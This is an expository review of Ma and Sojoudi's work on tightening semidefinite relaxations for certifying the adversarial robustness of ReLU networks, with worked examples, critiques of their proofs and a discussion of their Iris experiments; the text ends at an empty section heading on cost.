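# Ziye Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi on semidefinite verification of ReLU neural networks

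## What is being certified, and why does the semidefinite test leave a gap?

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove, rather than test, that a trained network behaves as its operator wants. Much of their work concerns small changes to the input. A classifier can label a picture correctly but mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. The altered copy is called an adversarial example. Certifying (or verifying) a network at a given input means proving that no input within a stated distance of that input changes the network's decision.

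In October 2020, Ziye Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi, both at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a preprint titled *Strengthened SDP Verification of Neural Network Robustness via Non-Convex Cuts*. It proposed a way to sharpen one well-known test of this kind by adding constraints, called cuts, round after round. The test uses semidefinite programming (SDP), a form of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. Ma and Sojoudi published a revised version in 2021 as *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*.

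In *Computational Methods for Non-convex Machine Learning Problems*, an invited talk at a 2022 workshop on formal verification, Sojoudi gave the motive for certification: practitioners often design heuristic algorithms for a particular application, but the theory behind them remains obscure, which limits their use in safety-critical systems. Testing a network with attacks cannot guarantee its robustness, because a better attack may succeed. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), who introduced the SDP test in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, recalled that attackers broke one proposed defence in five days and that one team broke seven defences from a single conference.

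### The certification problem

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies the activation function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. The whole network computes a function f. The input under study is x̄, and the inputs to guard against form an l-infinity ball around it, ‖x − x̄‖∞ ≤ ε, so each coordinate may move by at most ε.

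The acceptable outputs z form a safe set, Cz ≤ 0, for some given matrix C. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, explain how classification fits this form. If the right class is i*, then row i of C has a 1 in place i and a −1 in place i*, so that the row's condition reads "class i scores no higher than class i*". Each row c then has its own worst case:

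f* = max cᵀf(x) over all x with ‖x − x̄‖∞ ≤ ε.

The network is robust at x̄ if f* is at most 0 for every row. Certifying a ten-class digit classifier requires nine such maximisations per image.

Computing f* exactly is NP-hard. Each ReLU is on or off depending on the input. Anderson and colleagues prove that for one hidden layer it is enough to split the input set into one piece for each on/off pattern and solve a linear program on each piece. With 50 hidden neurons, this can require about 10¹⁵ linear programs.

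The test therefore solves a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every true network behaviour and some false ones. Its maximum, f̂, is at least f*, so if f̂ ≤ 0, then f* ≤ 0 and the network is certified. If f̂ is positive, the operator cannot tell from f̂ alone whether the network is vulnerable or the test is too pessimistic, because the point that attains f̂ may be a behaviour the network could never produce. The difference f̂ − f* is the relaxation gap, which Ma and Sojoudi's paper aims to reduce.

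### The triangle relaxation

The cheapest of the standard relaxations treats each ReLU separately. Suppose that a neuron's input x is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of z = max(x, 0) over that range is a bent line, and its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it, is a triangle:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These are linear inequalities, so replacing every ReLU in the network with its triangle gives a linear program (LP), which is quick to solve. For a neuron that is always on or always off, the triangle reduces to a line segment and the relaxation is exact. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter. The loss comes from relaxing each neuron separately, which lets the LP include combinations of neuron values that no single input could produce.

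### The semidefinite relaxation, step by step

Raghunathan and colleagues start from an exact restatement of the ReLU. The equation z = max(x, 0) holds precisely when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z(z − x) = 0.

The product forces z to be either 0 or x, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. The input range l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Without any relaxation so far, the certification problem now has a linear objective and linear or quadratic constraints.

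The next step, called lifting, stacks all the values in the network, inputs and neurons alike, into one vector x and introduces a matrix X whose entries stand for the products of pairs of those values. Every quadratic constraint is then linear in the entries of X. For a ReLU, z² = zx sets one entry of X equal to another. The only difficult constraint left is that X must equal the actual table of products, X = x xᵀ.

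The relaxation weakens that equation to X ⪰ x xᵀ, meaning that X − x xᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. Equivalently, the matrix with 1 in its corner, x along its border and X in its body is positive semidefinite. This matrix has rank one exactly when X = x xᵀ, so researchers often describe the relaxation as dropping a rank constraint. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, and solvers can find its global maximum.

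For deeper networks, the SDP repeats the same constraints for each layer, all inside one large matrix. The hidden layers need ranges too, which Raghunathan and colleagues compute by interval arithmetic, propagating the input box through the weights one layer at a time. The SDP is well defined without these ranges, but on their networks it then left more than 90% of test images uncertified.

### The missing half

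For symmetric matrices, the equation X = x xᵀ is equivalent to two inequalities, X ⪰ x xᵀ and X ⪯ x xᵀ, and the relaxation keeps only the first. Ma and Sojoudi correctly identify the discarded inequality as the source of the relaxation gap, since every other step was exact.

One half had to be discarded because a convex solver cannot take a non-convex constraint directly. Pick any direction φ, and let t = φᵀx and s = φᵀXφ. The half that stays requires s ≥ t², which is the convex region above a parabola. The discarded half requires s ≤ t², the region below the parabola. This region is not convex, because it contains the points (t, s) = (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1). Ma and Sojoudi use non-convex cuts to try to recover part of the discarded constraint by other means.

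Raghunathan and colleagues give a geometric picture of what the loss does to a neuron. Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so the SDP in effect replaces each number in the network with a vector. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector e, and a neuron's value is its vector's component along e. If a is the vector for a ReLU's input and b is the vector for its output, the condition z(z − x) = 0 becomes b·(b − a) = 0, so b lies on a sphere with a as its diameter. The conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x restrict b to a cap cut from that sphere by a plane.

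If a points along e, the largest value the SDP allows is the true ReLU value. If a tilts away from e, the cap rises above the true value, and its highest point has projection ½(a·e + |a|). For an input with a nonnegative value, the height of the cap is ½|a|(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between a and e. Ma and Sojoudi use this height as an upper bound on the gap at that neuron. The relaxation is exact when all the vectors lie on the same line as e.

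Ma and Sojoudi write that there is no constraint on the angle. That is slightly too strong, because the range of the input limits it indirectly. Rearranging the quadratic bound gives

X − x² ≤ (u − x)(x − l)

for a single value x, where X is the entry that stands for x². The excess has to vanish at either end of the range, and it can be largest in the middle. A narrower range leaves less room to tilt, which explains why the ranges for hidden layers matter so much in practice.

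### One neuron, worked through

For a single neuron z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 2, the largest value of z − (2/3)x is 2/3, reached only at the endpoints x = −1 and x = 2. The upper edge of the triangle gives the constraint z ≤ (2/3)(x + 1), so the LP also gives 2/3 and has no gap.

For the SDP, the input range gives X ≤ x + 2, and the top of the cap gives z ≤ ½(x + √X). Substituting one into the other leaves

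−x/6 + ½√(x + 2)

to maximise. The derivative is zero where √(x + 2) = 3/2, which gives x = 1/4, X = 9/4, z = 7/8 and a bound of 17/24. That exceeds the true maximum by 1/24. A real neuron with input 1/4 outputs 1/4; the triangle allows up to 5/6, and the SDP allows 7/8. The excess is visible in the matrix as well. A genuine input of 1/4 would have X = 1/16, far below 9/4, and the difference X − x xᵀ for the pair (x, z) has an eigenvalue of 175/64 along the direction (2, 1), where a genuine behaviour would have zero.

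A gap of 1/24 can be enough to stop the SDP from certifying a safe network. Suppose the network has a second hidden neuron, w = ReLU(x + 1), which is always on and so equals x + 1, and that the network counts as safe if z − (2/3)w ≤ 0. The true maximum of z − (2/3)w is 0, so the network is safe. The triangle LP gives an upper bound of 0 and certifies it, but the SDP gives 1/24, which is too high to certify it.

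So the SDP can be looser than the LP, although it is often described as the tighter relaxation. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues show that the SDP is inexact even for a neuron that never switches on. With an input range from −4 to 0, the true output is always 0, yet at x = −1 the SDP allows an output of 1/2. They remedy this by adding the triangle's upper edge to the SDP as a constraint.

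### What the SDP gains from many neurons

The SDP's advantage comes in networks with more than one neuron, where its single matrix links all the values. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, each between −ε and ε, and two neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε. The LP gives 3ε because it allows both neurons to reach the upper edges of their triangles at once. The SDP gives (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, because the vectors for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both built from the vectors for x₁ and x₂, so lengthening one eventually shortens the other.

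The SDP's advantage over the LP grows with the size of the layer. For a layer of m neurons and d inputs, with each weight drawn at random from −1 and +1, they prove that the LP bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2. The SDP bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m and d are equal, the LP bound is larger by a factor that grows like √d.

Their experiments support this. They tried to certify 1,000 test images at ε = 0.1 on a network with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits to resist attack. With the same interval-arithmetic ranges for both methods, the LP certified none of the images and the SDP certified all but 18%. A standard gradient-based attack fooled the network on 9%. The network is therefore vulnerable on between 9% and 18% of the images, and up to half of the SDP's failures may be due to the relaxation gap rather than the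 network. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, against 5 for the LP.

### Is the test exact for one hidden layer?

Ma and Sojoudi state that SDP relaxations of ReLU networks "are not tight even for single-layer instances", citing Zhang (2020), *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*. Later papers cite the same work for the seemingly opposite claim that the relaxation is exact for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions. Both claims have a basis in Zhang's paper because it treats two different problems.

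The usual attack problem is to find the smallest change to the input that makes a wrong class outrank the right one. Zhang reports that the SDP relaxation of this problem is often loose in practice. The theorems concern a modified problem, which is to find the smallest change that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. Batten and colleagues describe the result as applying to a variant. The two problems coincide only in the limit as ρ goes to infinity.

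Zhang completely settles the modified problem for one neuron. With a target output of 1 and a starting input of −1, for example, the relaxation is loose exactly when ρ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. For one hidden layer, the theorem gives sufficient conditions for the relaxation to be tight. Either ρ is so large that the starting input already meets the target, which makes the answer zero, or ρ is small compared with the smallest entry of the target and the layer's values before the ReLU are close enough to the target. The second case also requires W Wᵀ to be invertible, where W is the layer's weight matrix. This rules out any layer with more neurons than inputs, which is more restrictive than the word "mild" suggests.

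Tightness also has a strict meaning in this work. Zhang requires the rank-one solution to be the only solution, because the usual solvers converge to a solution of the highest rank available and would miss a rank-one solution if others existed. A relaxation can therefore return the correct number without being tight in this sense.

Ma and Sojoudi maximise a linear score over an l-infinity ball, which differs from both of Zhang's problems and is much closer to the usual attack problem. The exactness theorem does not cover this case, and the relaxation is loose on the single-layer, two-neuron network above, where the true maximum is 0 and the SDP bound is 1/24. Their statement is correct if it means that having one layer does not guarantee exactness, but it would be wrong as a claim that the relaxation is never exact for one layer.

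There is no such dispute about deeper networks. Zhang considers a neuron followed by a second one that applies the ReLU again. The function stays the same, since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), but the relaxation changes. With one layer, the output vector must lie in a ball around the target, and the shortest vector in that ball points along e. With two layers, the intermediate vector is constrained by a hyperboloid instead of a ball, and vectors that tilt away from e can be almost as short. In Zhang's tests on a convolutional network, the relaxation of the modified problem was exact in every case when only the first layer was included, and in no case when a second layer was added.

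## How does the method tighten the relaxation?

Ma and Sojoudi do not try to restore the discarded half, X ⪯ x xᵀ, all at once. They pick a direction φ and work with the single inequality

φᵀ(X − x xᵀ)φ ≤ 0,

which they call a non-convex cut. Every genuine network behaviour satisfies it, with equality. Imposing it along every vector of a basis would make the relaxation exact. The SDP already forces the left-hand side to be at least 0, so each cut would make it exactly 0, and a positive semidefinite matrix that gives 0 along every vector of a basis is the zero matrix.

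With t = φᵀx and s = φᵀXφ, the cut is s ≤ t², a non-convex condition that a convex solver cannot accept. Replacing the region s ≤ t² with its convex hull adds no constraint, because any point (t, s) lies between two points of the region far enough to its left and right, so the hull is the whole plane. The hull excludes points only when t has known bounds.

### Two alternatives: convex cuts and penalties

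The usual way to strengthen an SDP relaxation is to add convex cuts. The most common method, which Burer and Saxena (2009) describe in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, is the reformulation-linearization technique (RLT). It multiplies two linear inequalities that every solution satisfies and replaces each product of variables with the matching entry of X. Ma and Sojoudi apply RLT to the two linear ReLU inequalities, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x. They find that only one of the resulting products, (z − x)² ≥ 0, is missing from the SDP's constraints, and they prove that the SDP implies it anyway. They conclude that RLT cuts would add computing time without reducing the gap.

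That conclusion is too broad because it leaves out the range constraints. The list in Burer and Saxena's survey includes products of a variable's bounds with other linear inequalities, and some of these tighten the relaxation. In the one-neuron example, where z = ReLU(x) and −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, every feasible pair (x, z) satisfies (x + 1)(z − x) ≥ 0. At the SDP's solution, the lifted version of this product equals −5/16, so the constraint excludes that solution. Adding both this constraint and (2 − x)z ≥ 0 lowers the bound from 17/24 to the true maximum, 2/3.

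A penalty method changes the objective instead of the constraints. Ma and Sojoudi first consider adding φᵀ(x xᵀ − X)φ, summed over a basis, to the score cᵀz. This penalty is zero for any genuine behaviour of the network, so the penalised maximum is at least the true worst case f*. Their objection that it could fall below f*, which would make it useless as a certificate, is therefore mistaken. They also object that the penalised problem is not convex, and this is correct because it involves maximising the convex term (φᵀx)². A solver could stop at a local maximum, which can lie below f*.

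Luo, Bai and Peng (2019), in *Enhancing Semidefinite Relaxation for Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming via Penalty Methods*, construct a more careful penalty that gives tighter bounds than the standard SDP. They solve the penalized problem iteratively or by bisection. According to Ma and Sojoudi, the method adds a square-root term to the objective that keeps cᵀ(X − x xᵀ)c small. (Their formula has x xᵀ − X under the root, which makes the quantity there zero or negative; the order should be reversed.) Because c must be the vector in the objective, the method enforces the cut in only one direction.

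The violation may be very small along the objective direction c. Ma and Sojoudi expect the constraint along c to hold already in many cases, because X usually has low rank. The one-neuron example is roughly consistent with this. At the SDP's solution, φᵀ(X − x xᵀ)φ is about 0.04 when φ is the unit vector along c, compared with about 2.7 when φ is the unit vector along (2, 1).

### The secant step

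Suppose that t lies between a and b. Then (t − a)(b − t) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives t² ≤ (a + b)t − ab. For a genuine behaviour t² equals φᵀXφ, so

φᵀXφ ≤ (a + b)t − ab.

This bound is linear in x and X, so an SDP solver can use it. Its right-hand side is the chord joining the points on the parabola at t = a and t = b. Between those points the chord lies above the parabola, so the bound allows every point below the parabola and also a thin region of false points between the parabola and the chord.

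The SDP already has secants of this kind. Its range constraint x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu is the secant for one variable over that variable's whole range. Ma and Sojoudi add secants in other directions and on shorter intervals, an idea they take from Saxena, Bonami and Lee (2008), in *Convex Relaxations of Non-Convex Mixed Integer Quadratically Constrained Programs*, whose journal version appeared in 2010. If t ranges from l to u, then Q dividing points split the range into Q + 1 pieces. Every genuine behaviour has its t in one of these pieces and satisfies the secant bound there. With a single dividing point ξ, for example, either

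l ≤ t ≤ ξ and φᵀXφ ≤ (l + ξ)t − lξ,

or

ξ ≤ t ≤ u and φᵀXφ ≤ (ξ + u)t − ξu.

The height of the chord above the parabola is (t − a)(b − t), which is largest at the midpoint, where it equals (b − a)²/4. Integrating it from a to b gives the false area on that piece:

(b − a)³/6.

The widths of the pieces always add up to u − l. Since the cube is a convex function of a positive width, the sum of the cubes is smallest when all the widths are equal, and the total false area is then

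(u − l)³ / (6(Q + 1)²).

One dividing point in the middle cuts the false area to a quarter, and 20 equally spaced points cut it by a factor of 441. The false area approaches zero as Q grows.

When neurons are represented as vectors, the direction φ combines them into one vector. The part of this combined vector perpendicular to e, the vector for the constant 1, has squared length s − t². On a piece [a, b], the secant bound limits this squared length to (b − a)²/4, so on a narrow piece the combined vector must lie close to the line through e.

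Equal pieces are best only for minimizing total area. Saxena and colleagues use a single dividing point, which they place at the current solution's value of t. The chords meet the parabola there, so the error is zero at the solution to be excluded. Ma and Sojoudi space their grid equally regardless of where that solution is, so their method depends on having enough pieces.

### From "or" to a single inequality

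An SDP solver cannot handle constraints joined by "or". One workaround is to solve a separate SDP on each piece and keep the largest answer. This works for one direction, but with several directions each combination of pieces needs its own SDP, so five directions with 21 pieces each would need about four million.

Disjunctive programming, which Egon Balas developed for integer programming, avoids the multiplication by searching for one linear inequality that holds on every piece. Such an inequality also holds for any weighted average of points from different pieces, so it can go into the SDP as a convex constraint. The search is done by solving a cut-generating linear program (CGLP).

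To set it up, list all the entries of x and X in one long vector χ. Write the constraints of the relaxation as Aχ ≥ b, and the extra constraints of piece q as D_qχ ≥ d_q. The inequality αᵀχ ≥ β certainly holds on piece q if it is a combination of that piece's constraints with nonnegative weights μ_q and ν_q:

α = Aᵀμ_q + D_qᵀν_q, β ≤ bᵀμ_q + d_qᵀν_q.

The unknowns of the CGLP are α, β and the weights. The weights may differ from piece to piece, but α and β must be the same for all pieces. The program minimises αᵀχ* − β, where χ* is the current solution of the SDP. If the minimum is negative, χ* violates the new inequality, so the inequality is a cut worth adding. If the minimum is zero or positive, no inequality valid on all the pieces excludes χ*. Another condition fixes the scale of the weights, because otherwise scaling them up would increase the apparent violation without limit.

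Ma and Sojoudi write the condition on α with "≤", where Saxena and colleagues use "=". This weaker condition is safe only if all the entries of χ are nonnegative for genuine behaviours. Otherwise, the CGLP could produce an invalid cut, which could lead to a false certificate. ReLU outputs are never negative, and one can shift the inputs to make them nonnegative too.

Ma and Sojoudi write that Aχ ≥ b restates the SDP's constraints because they all become linear after lifting. The ReLU and range constraints do, but X ⪰ x xᵀ amounts to infinitely many linear inequalities, one for each square that has to be nonnegative, and a linear program can include only finitely many of them. Saxena and colleagues say explicitly that they use an outer approximation, a simpler set that contains the original one.

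Without these other constraints, a disjunction does little to tighten the relaxation. Over the whole range from l to u, the convex hull of the pieces is the region below the single long chord, however many pieces there are. The gain comes from combining each piece with the rest of the problem before taking the hull. Saxena and colleagues measured this on 129 small global optimisation problems. Convex cuts alone closed an average of 25% of the gap left by their starting relaxation. Adding the single long chord for each chosen direction raised this to 44%, and using the CGLP instead raised it to 76%.

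### The algorithm, round by round

Ma and Sojoudi's Algorithm 1 puts these steps in a loop. The user chooses the number of dividing points Q, a maximum number of rounds and an eigenvalue threshold γ. For each row c of the safe set, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary SDP relaxation to get a candidate solution (x*, X*).
2. Compute the eigenvectors of X* − x*x*ᵀ whose eigenvalues exceed γ. Each one is a direction φ in which the candidate violates the non-convex cut.
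3. For each φ, solve two auxiliary SDPs, one for the smallest and one for the largest value of φᵀx that the relaxation allows. These values are l and u.
4. Divide [l, u] into equal pieces, run the CGLP, and store the resulting inequality if the candidate violates it.
5. Solve the SDP again with all the stored cuts, and return to step 2 with the new candidate.

A round with m directions takes 2m auxiliary SDPs, m CGLPs and one final SDP. Cuts only remove points, so the bound never rises from one round to the next. It also stays at or above f*, because valid cuts never remove behaviour the network can actually produce. The operator can stop as soon as the bound is 0 or less.

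Step 2 corrects a sign error in the paper. Ma and Sojoudi call for the positive eigenvalues of x*x*ᵀ − X* in both the algorithm and the surrounding text, but that matrix has none because the SDP requires X ⪰ x xᵀ. Following the printed version literally would produce no directions and add no cuts, leaving the original SDP bound unchanged. Saxena and colleagues use X − x xᵀ, and the rest of the method makes sense only with that order.

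Eigenvectors are a natural choice of direction because, of all unit vectors, the one with the largest eigenvalue gives the largest violation of the cut. The range matters too. The error of a secant grows with the square of the range it covers, so a direction with a smaller violation but a much narrower range can give a stronger cut. Saxena and colleagues therefore also searched for combinations of eigenvectors with a narrow range, which raised the average gap closed in their tests from 76% to 81%. Ma and Sojoudi omit this search. They also compute l and u from the original SDP in every round, so the cuts already found do not narrow the ranges.

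### The one-neuron example, solved by splitting

The SDP's bound on z − (2/3)x was 17/24, at x = 1/4 and X = 9/4, while the true maximum is 2/3. The simplest direction to split is the input itself. Its range is from −1 to 2, so one dividing point goes in the middle, at 1/2. The secant bounds are then

X ≤ (1 − x)/2 on the left piece, from −1 to 1/2,

X ≤ 2.5x − 1 on the right piece, from 1/2 to 2.

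At x = 1/4 the left piece allows X to be at most 3/8, far below the 9/4 that the SDP used.

As before, the largest output the SDP allows is z = ½(x + √X), so the quantity to maximise is −x/6 + ½√X. On the left piece this becomes −x/6 + ½√((1 − x)/2), which decreases in x, so its maximum is at x = −1, where it equals 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. On the right piece it becomes −x/6 + ½√(2.5x − 1), which increases up to its maximum at x = 2, where it equals −1/3 + 1 = 2/3. Both pieces give the true maximum, so one split closes the gap. Any dividing point between −2/3 and 5/3, not only the midpoint, gives the same result.

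Since z − (2/3)x is at most 2/3 on both pieces, the inequality

z ≤ (2/3)(x + 1)

is a valid cut, and it is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The old solution violates it by 1/24. With the cut in place, the SDP also certifies the safe two-neuron network that it had failed to certify by the same margin.

The CGLP can produce this cut only if its linear constraints include suitable consequences of X ⪰ x xᵀ. On the left piece, the square (1 + x − 2z)² ≥ 0 is enough. Expanding it, lifting it and using z² = zx gives 1 + 2x − 4z + X ≥ 0. Together with X ≤ (1 − x)/2, this implies z ≤ (3/8)(x + 1), which is stronger than the cut. On the right piece, (2 + x − 2z)² ≥ 0 similarly gives z ≤ (3 + 6.5x)/8, which is at most (2/3)(x + 1) for every x up to 2. If A and b contained only the ReLU and range constraints, z would have no upper bound and the CGLP would produce no cut.

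Algorithm 1 would split the range of 2x + z, up to a factor of √5, rather than the range of the input. This is because X − x xᵀ has only one positive eigenvalue at the SDP's solution, and its eigenvector is (2, 1)/√5. The range of 2x + z is from −2 to 6, and splitting it in half at 2 also lowers the bound to 2/3.

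## How far do the proofs and experiments support the claims?

Ma and Sojoudi correctly claim that the bound Algorithm 1 returns never falls below the true worst case f* and never rises from one round to the next. They also claim that the bound strictly falls under certain conditions and reaches f* in the limit of infinitely many rounds and pieces, but their proofs of these two claims have gaps.

### The bound stays valid

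Theorem 2 begins with a chain of inequalities:

f* ≤ bound after round i ≤ bound after round i − 1 ≤ f̂,

where f̂ is the bound from the plain SDP. This follows from the validity of the cuts alone, whatever the directions and the number of pieces.

An implementation still has to get two details right. First, Q dividing points make Q + 1 pieces, but the printed CGLP includes only Q. This is probably a notation error, but a program that followed the printed version could produce an inequality that excludes genuine behaviours on the missing piece. Second, Algorithm 1 returns the score of the SDP solver's solution, which can be slightly below the true maximum if the solution is approximate. A rigorous certificate needs an upper bound from the dual problem instead.

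### When does a cut lower the bound?

Removing the current solution does not always lower the bound, because another solution may have the same score. Theorem 2 gives two conditions, either of which is supposed to guarantee that the bound strictly decreases once a CGLP has found a cut.

One condition for the guarantee is that the objective vector c, padded with zeros, lies in the null space of the matrix with 1 in its corner, x along its border and X in its body. Ma and Sojoudi write that large networks often satisfy this. But the first row of that matrix times the padded vector is cᵀz, so the current bound must be 0 whenever the condition holds. A bound of 0 already certifies that row of the safe set, so the guarantee applies only when the operator no longer needs it.

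The other condition is that Q goes to infinity, which no actual run can meet. Even in the limit, neither condition is enough. Suppose a network has inputs x between −1 and 1 and y between −1 and 2, neurons z = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(y), and the score −z. The true maximum and the SDP bound are both 0. Since v does not affect the score, one optimal solution of the SDP has x = −1, z = 0, y = 1/4 and v = 7/8, where the values of y and v are the false behaviour from the one-neuron example. The triangle's upper edge for v is a valid cut that removes this solution, but the bound stays at 0 because it was already exact. The theorem also needs at least the assumption that the bound is still above f*.

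Ma and Sojoudi say that a valid cut "normally" reduces the gap in practice, which is reasonable to expect. But their 2020 conclusion that a negative CGLP value guarantees a reduction is too strong.

### Does the bound become exact?

Lemma 2 is the exactness claim that the bound tends to f* as the number of rounds grows, provided that Q goes to infinity and the eigenvalue threshold γ is 0. Its one-sentence proof cites two theorems and Corollary 1. According to Corollary 1, every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue yields a valid cut as Q goes to infinity.

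A one-neuron example refutes the corollary. Let z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and maximise z − x/2. The true maximum is 1/2, at both ends of the range. The SDP bound is also 1/2, and one of the SDP's solutions is x = 0, X = 1, z = 1/2. For the pair (x, z), X − x xᵀ has the eigenvalue 5/4 along the direction (2, 1), so by the corollary there should be a cut that removes this solution. But the solution is the average of the neuron's true behaviours at x = −1 and x = 1. Any linear inequality that holds for both also holds for their average, so no valid linear cut removes it, however large Q is.

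The error comes from treating a union of pieces as convex. As Q grows, the union shrinks to the region s ≤ t² below the parabola, but a point that violates s ≤ t² can still lie in the union's convex hull, so no valid linear cut can remove it.

A worked example from Burer and Saxena shows the opposite outcome. It has three variables between 0 and 4 and the constraint 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 35. The SDP's solution is x = (4, 4, 3.75), with 15 as the entry for x₃², although 3.75² is about 14.06. The single long chord does not exclude this solution, which is a weighted average of (4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 0). But (4, 4, 4) violates the linear constraint because it gives 36. The CGLP uses that constraint, and one dividing point at x₃ = 2 is enough for it to find a cut.

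The failure of Corollary 1 in the one-neuron case does not weaken the bound. If a solution is an average of genuine behaviours, its score cannot exceed f*, so the bound is already exact. If the bound is above f*, a valid linear inequality, such as cᵀz ≤ f*, removes the solution. A repaired proof could start from this fact, but it would also have to show that Algorithm 1 finds suitable inequalities. Each CGLP splits along only one direction and represents the semidefinite constraint with finitely many linear inequalities, which can lose part of the constraint.

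A strict drop in every round is also not enough to prove that the bound converges to the true value. For example, a bound of 1/2 + 1/i after round i falls every time but never goes below 1/2, even if the true value is 0. Ma and Sojoudi give no minimum size for the drops and no other argument that would rule this out.

Ma and Sojoudi build on work that contains a sounder exactness theorem. In that work, Saxena and colleagues start from the SDP relaxation and choose as many mutually orthogonal directions as there are variables. They impose the non-convex cut along the first direction and take the closed convex hull of what remains, then repeat both steps on the resulting hull for each remaining direction. If the feasible region is bounded, the hull after this finite number of steps is exactly the convex hull of the genuine solutions, so the maximum of a linear score over it is the true maximum.

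Algorithm 1 differs from this procedure in two ways. It keeps at most one inequality per direction in each round, rather than the whole hull. As printed, it also builds every CGLP from the constraints of the original SDP, so later cuts do not build on earlier ones. In their tests, Saxena and colleagues copied the current relaxation, including its cuts, every third round and derived the next cuts from the copy. They also warn that optimising over the set for even one direction is probably NP-hard.

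Their results give some idea of how much of the gap such cuts close in practice. With eigenvector directions, the cuts closed more than 99.99% of the gap on 23 of the 129 test problems and less than 25% on 17. The problems had at most 50 variables, and each run was limited to 60 minutes.

Ma and Sojoudi also argue geometrically that if the vectors for two neurons point in nearly the same direction, the cut pushes both towards e, the vector for the constant 1. They derive this from a weighted sum over pairs of neurons by treating the weights as positive. But the weights are products of entries of φ, and when a product is negative, the inequality for that pair reverses. The cut controls only one combination of the vectors, and that combination can still lie along e when two vectors tilt in opposite directions.

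So the printed proof does not establish exactness, although Lemma 2 could still be true, perhaps for a version of the algorithm closer to the sequential procedure. Exactness proofs for other relaxations usually depend on stated conditions. For example, *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that DeepSDP is tight without added cuts under certain conditions.

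Deciding whether some allowed input makes a ReLU network violate a linear safety condition is NP-complete, so even with a correct proof, exact certification cannot be done in polynomial time on all networks unless P = NP. Ma and Sojoudi (2021) refer to an exponential-time worst case, a stronger claim than NP-completeness supports.

### The Iris experiments

Ma and Sojoudi tested the method on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. They used classifiers with 5, 10 and 15 hidden layers and allowed at most 10 rounds of cuts. They set the input radius ε to 0.15 for 5 and 10 hidden layers. For 15, they used 0.075 because they say larger networks are more sensitive to perturbation. They compared Algorithm 1 only with the plain SDP and the penalty method.

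For each setting, they report the share of data points certified and the average trace gap, tr(X) − xᵀx, which is zero exactly when the lifted matrix X equals x xᵀ. The 2020 results are below, with the trace gap in brackets.

| Hidden layers | Q | Plain SDP | Algorithm 1 | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% (below 0.000001) | 100% (below 0.000001) | 100% (0.48) |
| 10 | 20 | 20% (31.15) | 40% (27.09) | 20% (20.42) |
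| 15 | 5 | 0% (491.71) | 60% (61.10) | 0% (228.68) |
| 15 | 20 | 0% (491.71) | 60% (69.54) | 0% (228.68) |

The 15-layer network provides the best evidence for the method. The plain SDP certifies nothing there, while Algorithm 1 certifies 60% and reduces the trace gap to about an eighth of its original size. The 5-layer network left no room for improvement.

The trace gap is a poor guide to the quality of the bound. In the one-neuron example, the trace gap is 5/4 even though the SDP is exact. In the experiments, the penalty method has the smallest trace gap of the three methods at 10 layers but certifies no more than the plain SDP.

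Ma and Sojoudi do not state their sample size, but it seems to be only five flowers, because every percentage is a multiple of 20 and their plot of the bounds shows five data points per network. A result of 60% would then mean three flowers, with a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of about 15% to 95%.

The baseline may also be weak. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the SDP loses most of its power without good ranges for the hidden layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2020) note that only the input range is known in advance, but they do not describe how they obtained the hidden-layer ranges. Some of the improvement could therefore come from cuts that make up for poor ranges. Networks with four inputs are small enough that an exact mixed-integer solver might well have computed f*, which would have tested the claim of exactness directly and shown how many of the uncertified points were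 really vulnerable.

The 2021 version reports different percentages for some of the same settings:

| Setting | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, plain SDP | 20% | 0% |
| 10 layers, Algorithm 1 | 40% (Q = 20) | 80% (Q = 5) |
| 10 layers, penalty method | 20% | 0% |
| 15 layers, Algorithm 1, Q = 20 | 60% | 100% |

Ma and Sojoudi do not explain the changes. The 10-layer figures are the hardest to explain, because all three average trace gaps are identical in the two versions. A different Q cannot explain why the plain SDP went from 20% to 0%, since the plain SDP does not use Q. Algorithm 1 is also unlikely to produce the same trace gap to two decimals with 6 pieces as with 21. The solutions may have stayed the same while the rule for counting a point as certified changed, or one of the tables may contain an error.

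Ma and Sojoudi also changed their advice on choosing Q. In 2020 they concluded that once a small Q yields a valid cut, a larger one generally brings no improvement, but in 2021 they concluded the reverse. Both conclusions rest on weak evidence, with perhaps five data points per network.

In both versions, Algorithm 1 certifies more points than the plain SDP on the deeper networks, and this effect is probably real. But the networks are Iris classifiers with four inputs and three classes, so the 2020 conclusion's phrase "large-scale networks" does not fit them, even though they are deep.

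### What the cuts cost

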